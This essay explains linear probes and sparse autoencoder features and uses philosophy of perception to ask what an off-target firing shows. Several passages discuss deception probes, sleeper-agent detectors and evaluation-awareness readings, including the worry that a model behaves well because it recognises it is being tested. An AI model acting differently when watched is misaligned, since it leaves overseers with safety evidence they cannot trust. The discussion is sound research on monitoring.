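# What Probe and Feature Activations Show About What a Model Detects

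## What are probes and features, and what does it mean for one to fire?

Probes and features are two ways of reading a language model's internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers the model computes while processing it. A feature is a direction or unit within those numbers that researchers take to stand for one property. They often find features with a second neural network called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers name probes and features after whatever they seem to respond to, so there are deception probes, features for typing errors and probes for whether a prompt is a test. A probe or feature "fires" when its response to an input is strong enough. Both also fire on some inputs where the named property is absent.

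### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), often several thousand long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention module moves information between token positions, so the vector at "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

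Layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Unrolled, h_ℓ is the original token vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have written. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and it is where most probes take their readings. The activation h is the vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 60 layers that reads 1,000 tokens therefore produces 60,000 such vectors, none of which means anything to a person looking at it.

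A single number in h usually doesn't track one concept, since single units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. Researchers therefore use directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that a concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the concept's strength is roughly how far h extends along that direction. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on this assumption. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

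### Linear probes

A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p looks like a probability that the target (the property the probe is meant to detect) is present.

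The weights come from labelled data. Researchers collect inputs, label each one 1 if it has the target and 0 if it doesn't, run the model on all of them, and record h at a chosen layer and token. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels. Training the probe does not change the language model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes honest and deceptive responses, records the residual stream at every layer at the last token of the response, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Using the last token assumes that the model has committed to honesty or deception by then.

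A cruder way to get w is to average the activations for inputs with the target and subtract the average for inputs without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy version with three neurons. If thoughts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], the line from zero to that point might be "the cat direction".

A probe gives each input a score, and it fires when the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Papers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen input with the target scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it (1 is perfect, 0.5 is a coin toss). AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but how often the probe fires does. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification. With the threshold set so that the probe fires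 on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, the same probe caught only 18.9% of them. For a large share of these transcripts, then, whether the probe fired depended on how many false alarms the experimenters would accept. The activations came from a different model (GLM-4.7-Flash) re-reading what Gemini agents had done, so the probe was detecting a state of GLM-4.7-Flash rather than of the agents.

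Suppose activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and a researcher has trained a probe to distinguish prompts that test the model from prompts that ordinary users send. The trained probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1, and its threshold is p = 0.5. Input A is a question from a safety benchmark. Input B is an old exam paper that a student has pasted in with a request for help.

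| Input | Is someone testing the model? | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: benchmark question | Yes | (1.5, 0.2, 0.8) | 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.2 | 0.90 |
| B: student's exam paper | No | (1.1, 0.4, 0.6) | 2.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.1 | 0.75 |

The probe fires on both. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would stop it from firing on B, but the probe would then miss every real test that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of each score comes from the first number in h, and two explanations for that number fit the scores equally well. It may rise when the model detects that someone is testing it, in which case the exam paper triggered it by mistake. Or it may rise with exam-like wording, which benchmark questions also happen to use.

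### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. With h for the activation, the first half of the network (the encoder) computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

and the second half (the decoder) rebuilds the activation from the result:

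ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than h, and each entry f_i is the activation strength of one feature. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero, typically by minimising the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. A dictionary typically holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim and colleagues. Usually fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input.

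An SAE computes each feature in almost the same way that a probe computes its score: f_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i), a weighted sum of the activation with a different function applied at the end. Unlike a probe, an SAE learns its weights without labels such as "deceptive" or "test". It learns directions that help it reconstruct activations accurately from a few active features, and only some of these directions match human categories.

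A feature usually counts as firing when its value is above zero, so the encoder determines the cut-off. In a JumpReLU encoder, each feature has its own learned threshold. A Top-k encoder keeps only the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can fail to fire just because others had larger values.

The word "feature" is also used in different ways. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour related to that concept. Kim and colleagues follow the more common usage and call every entry of f a feature. Calling something a feature in the stricter sense implies that the model uses the information researchers can read from it, which is a separate question from whether they can read it.

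### How probes and features get their names

Researchers name a probe after its training labels, so a probe trained to separate honest from deceptive answers is called a deception probe. But labels rarely isolate one property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers a "truth probe" trained only on cases where the model does as instructed and the instructed answer is true. In these cases, "true" and "the answer the prompt prescribes" give identical labels, so training a probe for either property yields the same w and b. The labels differ only when the model is instructed to deceive, because the true answer and the prescribed answer are then opposites. In that setting, a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 as a truth detector has an AUROC of 0.7 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The two figures must add up to one because the labels are reversed. Interpreting the 0.3 as a truth probe breaking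 down assumes that the probe was detecting truth to begin with.

Sometimes a probe's name implies more than its training labels support. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector was the difference between the model's average activations on short dialogues where the assistant answers yes to a question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and on those where it answers no. It identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers explained that triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The detector therefore worked very well as a monitor, but its success is weaker evidence that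 the direction represents an intention to defect, because many other directions might have worked too.

Features get their names after training. Someone collects the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and looks for what they share. In examples from Kim and colleagues, a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is labeled the mathematics feature, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is labeled the typo feature. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers use another language model to read the activating examples and write a description, and often a further model to score that description. There is no known correct description to check either model's output against.

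The resulting names can be quite specific. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic applied to its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats any such description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, and rates a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples. The labeling procedure starts from the strongest activations, so it may never examine weaker ones, or inputs that match the description but don't activate the feature.

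### Off-target activation and two hasty inferences

An off-target activation is a firing on an input that lacks the target, such as the student's exam paper. Engineers would call it a false positive and count how often it happens, but "false" implies that the name is right and the firing is wrong, which "off-target" does not.

Whether a firing counts as off-target also depends on exactly what the label means. A firing on the exam paper is off-target if the label means "someone is testing the model", but it might be on-target if the label means "the model takes the prompt for a test", since the model could have been fooled. Phrases like "evaluation awareness" are easily used for both the situation and the model's interpretation of it.

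People who look at a firing tend to draw one of two conclusions:

- "It fired, so the model detected the target."
- "It fired without the target, so it does not stand for the target."

When a probe or feature firing is the only evidence, it is hasty to conclude that the model detected a test. Papers on evaluation awareness often draw conclusions of this kind, with varying caution. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, ran them over existing datasets for testing deception, and concluded that models "may recognise" many of the prompts as evaluations. The probe scores directly establish only that the activations for those prompts fall on the same side of a boundary as the activations for the test prompts in the training data, and a shared style of writing could put them there. *Evaluation Awareness in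 Language Models* (2026) found such a boundary at some layers in all six open-weight models it covered, and makes the stronger claim that evaluation awareness is an empirical capacity of language models. It also supports that claim with an experiment in which changing the residual stream along the relevant directions gave some control over evaluation awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explicitly describes the model as having beliefs. It used a tool that translates activations into sentences, found cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", and checked these cases with independent methods.

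It is equally natural to conclude from input B that the probe has the wrong name. A description such as "fires on tests" is a prediction, and it fails when the probe fires on a student's exam paper. But a smoke alarm set off by shower steam is still a smoke alarm, because its makers decided what it was for. No one chose such a purpose for a direction in a language model, so anyone who says that it misfired needs another way to establish what it was supposed to respond to.

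AI companies now cite internal readings when they judge whether a model is safe. Much of their evidence comes from watching how models behave in tests, and that evidence is weaker if the models can tell they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic conceded in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document of test results that accompanies the model. In the automated behavioural audit, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model assigns the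 score. A score of 6 requires internal readouts that connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made, so a firing alone is not enough.

If those readouts mark recognition of a test, the model may have behaved well in 43% of the transcripts because it recognized that it was being tested. But the readouts might instead mark something more common in audits than in ordinary use, such as contrived scenarios or requests for harmful help. In that case the 43% describes the audit's prompts, and the behavioural results could be more reliable than the figure suggests. A reviewer who rejected the measure because the same readouts were also active in ordinary conversations could be discarding a correct warning.

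## Can a capacity to recognise something be used when that thing is absent?

A man sees an orange sock at dusk, and it looks red to him. Philosophers of perception have argued for decades about whether he used his capacity to recognise red and made a mistake, or didn't use it at all because nothing red was there. The same question arises when a feature labelled "red" fires on a text with nothing red in it. If the first view is right, the firing can be a use of a capacity to recognise red even though it is mistaken.

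### Schellenberg's account of perceptual capacities

The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg defends the first description in *Perceptual Capacities*. Her view, which she calls capacitism, is that perceiving consists in employing perceptual capacities. A perceptual capacity is a mental capacity to tell things of one type apart from their surroundings and pick them out. These capacities are simpler than concepts, so animals and young infants can have them too. A perceiver always picks out a particular, meaning one object, one event, or one instance of a property, such as the redness of this apple.

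Schellenberg analyses these capacities through eight conditions. Five of them bear on off-target firings:

- Function: a capacity C has the function of discriminating and singling out particulars of a specific type.
- Individuation: the particulars that C functions to single out make it the capacity it is and distinguish it from others.
- Possession: a subject has C if and only if she would be in a position to discriminate and single out any particular of that type, were she perceptually related to it.
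- Fallibility: when a subject employs C, either she singles out a relevant particular, and C fulfils its function, or she singles out none, and C fails to fulfil it. The employment is the same either way.
- Asymmetry: employing C with success is more basic than employing it without success.

The remaining conditions are that a capacity can be used more than once and that any use of it depends on physical processes and information processing.

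*Accuracy Conditions, Functions, Perceptual Discrimination* (Schellenberg, 2019) uses an example to distinguish discriminating from singling out. Raul looks at a surface that is partly red and partly blue. He registers the same difference between the patches whether he uses his capacity for red or his capacity for blue, but he singles out the red patch with the first and the blue patch with the second. So we can't infer which capacity he used from the fact that he can tell the patches apart. A linear probe that separates red inputs from blue ones has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of its weights w and bias b turns a red probe into a blue probe.

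Most of the detail in the possession condition specifies which failures are compatible with having a capacity. To be perceptually related to something, a person needs decent light, working sense organs and a suitable distance from it. Schellenberg also assumes that the person is awake and alert and that nothing exotic interferes. Someone who is drunk or in the dark still has her capacity for red. A person can also miss something in good conditions, as when Miriam, absorbed in a painting, doesn't see a speck of dust on its frame that she could single out if she attended to it. A person can even have a capacity she never uses, though Schellenberg adds that the capacity exists only if someone has used it successfully.

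Schellenberg explains how a capacity can be fallible by comparing it with a heart, which has the function of pumping blood but may fail to pump. In the same way, a person called Sam may employ her capacity for red with nothing red in front of her. She has used the capacity, but it has failed to fulfil its function because its target is absent. Schellenberg calls this employing a capacity "baselessly" and also compares it with speech. Someone who points at an empty field and says "That's a horse" is using the same concept he would use in front of a real horse, even though he fails to refer to anything.

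The asymmetry condition explains why Sam's mistakes don't change what her capacity is for. To describe what she did wrong, we have to mention red, the thing she would have singled out if it had been there. The capacity's function is to single out red, and Schellenberg holds that this remains so even if people use the capacity unsuccessfully more often than not.

Schellenberg also holds that a capacity's function is natural, meaning that it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Many philosophers explain natural functions by history. They say hearts are for pumping because evolution selected hearts that pumped. Schellenberg accepts the history but denies that it settles the function, since hearts could have come about in some other way and still have had the function of pumping blood. A person who tells colours apart with an implant can have capacities with the same function as the ones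 someone else was born with. Natural functions needn't be biological either. Schellenberg says in passing that a computer can have one, but she doesn't explain what would give a computer its function. Still, on her view, lacking an evolutionary past doesn't prevent a trained network from having functions.

Putting the conditions together gives three levels at which to analyse a mental state:

1. What the capacity is for.
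2. Which capacity the subject is employing, whatever her surroundings.
3. Whether, in these surroundings, the employment succeeds.

A perception and a perfectly matching hallucination are alike on the second level and differ on the third.

### A "red" feature with nothing red in the text

Schellenberg writes about perceivers who single out particulars. Treating one feature's response to a type of text as the use of a capacity extends her account and needs its own argument. I will assume for now that the extension works.

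Researchers might label a sparse autoencoder feature "red" because it fires most strongly on passages about strawberries, fire engines and stop signs. The feature could also fire on the sentence "The firm has been in the red since March", which contains the word "red" but mentions nothing of that colour.

The first level is what the feature is for. Its label can't settle this, because a natural function doesn't depend on what an interpreter calls it, but suppose the feature really is for red things. The second level is whether the feature was in use. It was, because the encoder applied the same weights and threshold to this sentence as to the strawberries, and the result was above zero. The third level is whether it succeeded. It didn't, because there was nothing red to respond to, so the firing was a failed use of a capacity for red.

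Now suppose instead that the feature is for the word "red". Its activation on the sentence is the same, but the feature has fired correctly and the researchers have chosen the wrong label. The size of the activation is therefore no evidence for one reading over the other.

Both hasty inferences confuse levels. A capacity is used in the same way whether it succeeds or fails, so a feature's firing (second level) doesn't establish that the model detected red (third level). A capacity also keeps its function when it fails, so firing without red (a failure on the third level) doesn't rule out that the feature stands for red (first level).

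A feature can respond selectively to its target even if most of its firings are off-target, which happens easily when the target is rare. Suppose 1 passage in 100 describes something red, and a feature fires on 90% of those passages and 5% of the others. Over 10,000 passages, it will fire on 90 that describe something red and 495 that don't, so about 85% of its firings are off-target. Yet it is 18 times as likely to fire on a passage that describes something red as on one that doesn't.

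### Why possession comes first

This reasoning could excuse any label. Someone who had named the same feature "cheese" could say that it has a capacity for cheese that fails on strawberries, fire engines and overdrafts. The possession condition rules this out. *Phenomenal evidence and factive evidence* (Schellenberg, 2015) gives the minimal version, using red as the example. We count as having a capacity to single out red only if we could use it when something red is present and nothing else is wrong. Likewise, if the feature does not activate on clear descriptions of cheddar and brie, it has no capacity for cheese, so no such capacity could have failed on the strawberries.

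Calling the overdraft firing a failed employment therefore presupposes that a capacity for red exists, and someone has to show that it does. Showing that the feature fires on strawberries, fire engines and stop signs is not enough, because the condition covers any particular of the type. The feature should also fire on bricks and blood, and on descriptions that never use the word "red". It must also distinguish red things from other things, because a feature that fired on every sentence would fire on every sentence about something red.

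A feature can have the capacity to recognise something and still sometimes fail to activate when that thing is present. For instance, a Top-k encoder keeps only the k strongest features, so it can discard a "red" feature on a passage about a red barn if other features are stronger. This is closer to the case of Miriam and the speck of dust than to blindness. But a researcher who explained every miss this way could again defend any label, so each explanation needs its own evidence, such as the feature's value before the encoder discarded it.

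Passing these tests would still not prove that the feature's function is to detect red things. If it fires equally well on red things and on talk of debt, it meets the condition for detecting "red things" and also for detecting "red things or debts". If its function is the second, firing on the sentence about the firm is a success. So a feature must have the capacity to recognise something before it can fail at detecting it, but something else has to determine what its function is.

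The same order applies to the student's exam paper from the earlier example. A researcher must show a capacity to recognise tests before calling the probe's response to the paper a failed recognition of a test. Showing this requires both real tests that don't look like exams and exam-like texts that aren't tests.

### Lucky hits

The target can also be present while something else causes the firing. *How to be a capacitist* (Kelp, 2023) describes a parallel case for human sight. You are looking at a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by looking, and a real dog is hidden behind it. You correctly believe that there is a dog in front of you. But you singled out the robot, so you used your capacity to single out dogs without success.

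This is a Gettier case, a justified, true belief that falls short of knowledge. In *Perceptual Capacities, Knowledge, and Gettier Cases*, Schellenberg (2017) groups perceptual cases of this kind with hallucinations. For perceptual knowledge, she requires a mental state that has its content because the person used the right capacity successfully. A true belief and the use of that capacity are not enough. The hidden dog makes the belief true, but it doesn't make the use of the capacity successful.

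Features can have lucky hits too. Here is how four invented sentences come out if the feature is for red things and has already met the possession condition:

| Sentence | Is something red described? | What set off the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She picked a ripe strawberry." | Yes | The strawberry | Function fulfilled |
| "The firm has been in the red since March." | No | The idiom | Employed, function not fulfilled |
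| "The firm, deep in the red, sold its crimson van." | Yes | The idiom | Lucky hit |
| "They parked the crimson van outside." | Yes | Nothing, it stayed silent | Not employed |

In the third sentence, the position of the firing shows what caused it. A standard language model reads from left to right, so the vector at "red" can't contain anything from "crimson", which comes later, and the van can't have made the feature fire there. Scoring by whole sentences still counts the third row as correct, just like the first. Accuracy and AUROC don't reflect this difference whenever the scoring records only whether the target was somewhere in the input. To tell the rows apart, a researcher has to test the cause, for instance by deleting the van and seeing whether the feature still fires on the idiom.

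A success that depends on luck is still a success. In her 2019 replies, Schellenberg considers a prosthetic eye with a loose wire that connects only now and then. She says that when it connects, the person sees and even gains knowledge. She says the same of a man who happens to look at the one real barn in a county full of barn façades. Both are lucky, but each singles out the thing they see. A feature that works only intermittently can likewise fulfil its function when it does work. The third sentence is different because the feature would have fired without the van.

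### Disjunctivists deny the common element

Schellenberg's view requires that employing a capacity be the same in success and in failure, and disjunctivists reject this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) describes them as denying that a single account of conscious experience covers perception, illusion and hallucination. The philosopher Alan Millar holds a related view about abilities. In a passage that Schellenberg quotes, he says that if he had wrongly judged some plants to be azaleas, he would not have exercised his ability to recognise azaleas. He calls exercising such an ability "a success notion". By that standard, the man with the orange sock did not use a capacity to recognise red.

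Schellenberg (2019), in *Perceptual Consciousness as a Mental Activity*, argues that perception and hallucination share a common element. In her example, Percy sees a white cup on a desk, and Hallie has a hallucination of one that seems exactly the same from the inside. Schellenberg says their experiences match because both employ the same capacities, though only Percy's succeed. According to Fish (2017), in *Disjunctivism*, opponents ask disjunctivists how a hallucination can be indiscriminable from a perception if the two share no common factor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply that goes back to Michael Hinton. "It seems to her that there is a white cup" can be true either because she sees one or because she is hallucinating one, so its truth in both cases doesn't imply that they share some further ingredient.

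In *Perceptual Capacities*, Schellenberg doesn't claim to refute Millar. She says she will give reasons for treating capacities as fallible and set aside the arguments against infallible ones. The dispute matters much less for a feature. Whichever side is right about Percy and Hallie, the strawberry sentence and the overdraft sentence pass through the same encoder weights, so their processing has something in common. A disjunctivist can accept that and still deny that they are two uses of one recognitional ability. Both sides agree that the feature detected nothing red when it fired on the overdraft sentence. As Schellenberg reads Millar, a person who gets it wrong lacks the capacity at that moment, but that is no reason to say she will lack it the next time something red appears. So the second hasty inference doesn't follow on his view either.

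### What "recognise" commits a speaker to

Millar's claim about the verb is better supported. In *Recognition*, Dietz (2022) argues that "recognise" entails both truth and knowledge. It makes no sense to say that John recognised that the car was on fire but it wasn't, or that he recognises that Pluto is a dog but doesn't know it. Dietz classes "recognise" as an achievement verb, like "win". Such verbs describe the endpoint of a process, which is why "she recognised for an hour that she was thirsty" sounds as wrong as "she won for an hour".

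If Dietz is right, no one ever recognises a test that isn't there. "The model recognised that it was being tested" means that someone was testing the model and that it came to know this. A probe score alone establishes neither. Even on a genuine benchmark question, where someone is testing the model, the probe could be right by luck.

"Recognise" is a success verb, but a capacity to recognise can still be used unsuccessfully, just as an archer can use her skill at hitting targets and miss. Schellenberg treats "single out" as a success verb too. On her view, one can single out a particular or fail to, but cannot single it out incorrectly. She uses "employ" for both outcomes. For probes and features, it is safest to follow her and use "recognise" and "detect" only for successes.

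Dietz also criticises Millar for using recognition to explain perceptual knowledge. If recognising that something is a tomato is more or less coming to know that it is one, the explanation assumes the knowledge it is meant to explain. If Millar means recognising particular objects, the claim is false, because a person can see that one thing is next to another without recognising either of them. Researchers who explain a model's behaviour by saying that it "recognised" something face the first problem, because the word describes a result without explaining how the model reached it.

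### Is "red" one capacity or several?

Hornett (2021), in *Perceptual capacities, discrimination, and the senses*, objects to distinguishing capacities from one another only by what they function to single out. On Schellenberg's account, a person uses the same capacity to single out cubes by touch and by sight. Someone who goes blind therefore loses no perceptual capacity, even though losing one would explain very well why she can no longer tell shapes by looking. Schellenberg accepts this result, saying that a person with damaged sense organs can still have the capacity but be unable to use it successfully.

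Hornett thinks that Molyneux's question is a worse problem for Schellenberg's account. A person born blind can tell cubes from spheres by touch. If doctors gave her sight, could she tell which was which by looking? Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this in people whose sight was restored. On Hornett's reading, Schellenberg's account implies that the answer is yes without any experiment, because the patient already has both capacities and now has working eyes. Hornett considers the objection that doctors might restore her sight only partly, and replies that the question was always about people who can see properly. He concludes that capacities must be distinguished partly by the senses they involve, and he proposes a small number of broad capacities that can be better or worse in many respects.

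Hornett's objection also matters in practice for features. A "red" feature may respond to English descriptions of red things but not to French ones, or to FF0000, the code for red on a web page. If the target alone determines the capacity, then the English results establish a capacity for red, and the French failures are like failures to see red in bad viewing conditions. If Hornett is right, recognising red in French could be a separate capacity that no one has yet shown to exist. His approach is the better guide here, because researchers have to test whether a feature's response carries over from one format to another, and a theory of capacities shouldn't decide that in advance.

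### Does employing a capacity give anyone evidence?

Schellenberg uses capacities to explain why perception gives us evidence. Hallie's hallucination gives her some reason to believe that there is a cup, because she is employing capacities whose function is to single out cups. Schellenberg calls this weak kind of evidence "phenomenal". Percy has phenomenal evidence too, but he also has factive evidence, which he gets only because he actually singles out a cup. Schellenberg considers factive evidence sufficient for knowledge.

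The philosopher Matthew McGrath doubts that capacities can provide evidence. As Schellenberg presents his objection, she has declined to appeal to either a capacity's history or its reliability, so she can only treat a capacity as a kind of disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and dispositions do not in general provide evidence. Schellenberg agrees about dispositions but replies that they manifest passively under the right conditions, whereas a capacity is a mental tool that a subject uses more or less deliberately. Kelp objects more broadly that wishful thinking is also a capacity, and it shouldn't produce knowledge however successfully someone exercises it, so we need to tell good capacities from bad ones before capacities can explain anything about knowledge.

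A researcher who reads a feature from outside can mostly stay out of this argument, because her evidence comes from rates. In the example above, a firing raises the chance that a passage contains something red from 1% to about 15%, whether or not the feature has a function. A monitor needs reliability, which Schellenberg leaves out of her account. Knowing that a firing was a use of a capacity for red adds no further evidence that the passage contains something red, but it does help the researcher decide how to interpret the firings that turn out to be wrong.

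### From perceivers to features

Several parts of Schellenberg's account are hard to extend to features. The capacities she describes single out particulars, like this apple's redness, and she says explicitly that they do not function to single out general kinds. A feature returns one number, which may indicate that something red is described but not which thing. A passage about a red barn and a red truck may give the same value as a passage about only one of them. The token where the feature fires can only partly substitute for "this one", because attention mixes in material from earlier in the text.

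Schellenberg also uses "discrimination" more narrowly than people who test probes do. She means registering differences between things that are actually present, such as a leaf and the foliage around it, whereas a probe separates one input from others that the model isn't reading at the time. French, in *Review of The Unity of Perception*, questions whether even human perception always needs discrimination in Schellenberg's sense. Someone could wake from a dreamless sleep, hear a single sustained organ note with no other sound to distinguish it from, and fall asleep again. Testing across inputs avoids this puzzle, but only by using a different notion of discrimination.

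Her answer to McGrath makes the extension even harder. A feature fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold, not deliberately, so by her own contrast it looks like a disposition rather than a capacity.

In *Perceptual Capacities*, Schellenberg places the employment of a capacity at the level of the subject's mental states, and the computations that support it at a lower level. A feature belongs to the lower level. The claim closest to her view would be that the model employs a capacity and the feature's activity is part of how it does so. That claim needs evidence that the rest of the model relies on the feature, and it treats the model as a subject of mental states. Schellenberg leaves some room for a looser use of the idea. In 2015 she wrote that the visual system uses many capacities below the level of the person, and in her 2019 replies she favoured analysing the mind in terms of capacities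 on multiple levels.

A more modest extension compares a feature to a heart. A heart doesn't perceive or single out anything, but it is a component with a function that it keeps even when it fails to pump. If a feature can be a component in that sense, one of its firings can be a failure even if the model hasn't perceived, believed or recognised anything. This version drops the mental act of employing a capacity and keeps three claims: the feature has a function, a single failure doesn't remove that function, and calling a firing a failure requires first showing that the feature can succeed.

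We still need a way to find out what a capacity's function is. Schellenberg separates this question from what the function is and how the capacity came to have it. She sets it aside because her project doesn't need to answer it, which is reasonable when the example is Sam and the colour red, since no one doubts that people can see red. But when a feature was named after the inputs that activate it most strongly, we can't assume that its function is to detect what the name describes.

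## What decides which thing a feature is supposed to detect?

When a feature labelled "red" fires on a sentence about an overdraft, that is an error only if the feature is supposed to detect red things. Philosophers call what a state stands for its content, and the state itself the vehicle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input. The vehicle is easy to identify, but it is much harder to say what makes its content, for example, cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

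### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state stands for whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Seeing a dog puts someone's brain into a certain state, but seeing a horse in bad light can cause the same state. On this theory, the state then stands for "dog or horse in bad light", so it was right about the horse. The same applies to anything else that causes the state, so it can never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for a statement with "or" in it.

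A feature that has the label A but also fires on B raises the same problem, and measuring the correlation more carefully makes it worse. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average uncertainty about its value. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. Suppose that in the earlier invented example of the "red" feature, with its 10,000 passages, the 495 off-target firings fall on exactly the passages about debt.

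| Candidate target | Passages with it | Firings on them | Firings elsewhere | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 100 | 90 | 495 | 0.033 bits |
| Red things or debt | 595 | 585 | 0 | 0.314 bits |

The firings carry more than nine times as much information about the disjunction as about red things. The best-fitting target is always the complete list of inputs on which the feature fires, so a researcher who chose the target by strength of correlation could avoid counting any firing as an error.

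We also have to choose how far along the causal chain to look. Landau and Keren point out that reflected light and an image on the retina come between the dog and the brain state, and the state could stand for any of them. In a language model, a "test" feature could stand for particular phrases, exam-like style, the text of a real test, or the fact that someone is testing the model.

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, tried to solve the disjunction problem with a learning period. He proposed that a state gets its content from what it indicated while the learner was still receiving corrections, so anything new that sets it off later can be an error. Fodor answered that a horse at dusk would also have set off the state during learning if one had come by. The difficulty is worse for language models, because the off-target firings already happen during training. Training has a clear end, when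 developers freeze the weights, but the training text is full of companies "in the red".

### Three theories and a frog

Most philosophers who want to allow for error now appeal to function. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain the idea with a frog's neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. The state's content depends on what ought to cause it and what the frog ought to use it for, and a history of selection determines both. A state can then misrepresent either because something other than its target causes it or because the rest of the system uses it in a way that doesn't suit its content.

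Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics, from the Greek word for purpose. They disagree about what the function is. The standard test case is a frog that snaps at any small, dark thing that moves past it. In the wild this is nearly always a fly, but in a laboratory the frog will snap at a lead pellet too.

Ruth Millikan looks at the state's consumer, the part of the system that acts on it. The frog's snapping and swallowing have helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of them. So the state means "food there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. On this theory, most firings can be errors. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how philosophers and scientists use the idea of representation, gives a similar example. An animal may do well with a "predator nearby" state that is usually wrong, because running from nothing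 does much less harm than failing to run from a predator.

For Karen Neander, what a state is supposed to detect depends on the mechanism that produces it. A frog's visual system can respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Its function is to produce the state when something small, dark and moving appears. The pellet fits that description, so the state is correct even though the pellet isn't food. The state would be wrong if brain damage caused it to occur in front of something large.

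Nicholas Shea asks which correlation explains the system's success at a task that evolution or learning has stabilised. Small dark things matter to the frog only because they are usually food, so the state's correlation with food at that spot explains more directly why snapping works. Shea therefore agrees with Millikan that the frog's response to a pellet is a mistake. But he also holds that learning within a single lifetime can create functions. If a keeper gave the frog a fly every time it snapped at a pellet, and the frog learned from this, snapping at pellets could become part of what the state is for.

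Experiments on frogs don't decide between these theories. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs attacked cardboard cutouts that resembled worms only in shape and movement. This suggests that the frog's prey detection uses only those properties, as Neander would expect. Millikan can accept the finding and still say that the frog's state misrepresents the cardboard as food. She and Neander agree about how the mechanism works but disagree about which part of it fixes the content.

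### What gradient descent selects

No one bred language models, but gradient descent shaped their weights. At each step, training changes every weight w according to

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the current batch of text, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, so the rule moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and it contains no term for red things or tests.

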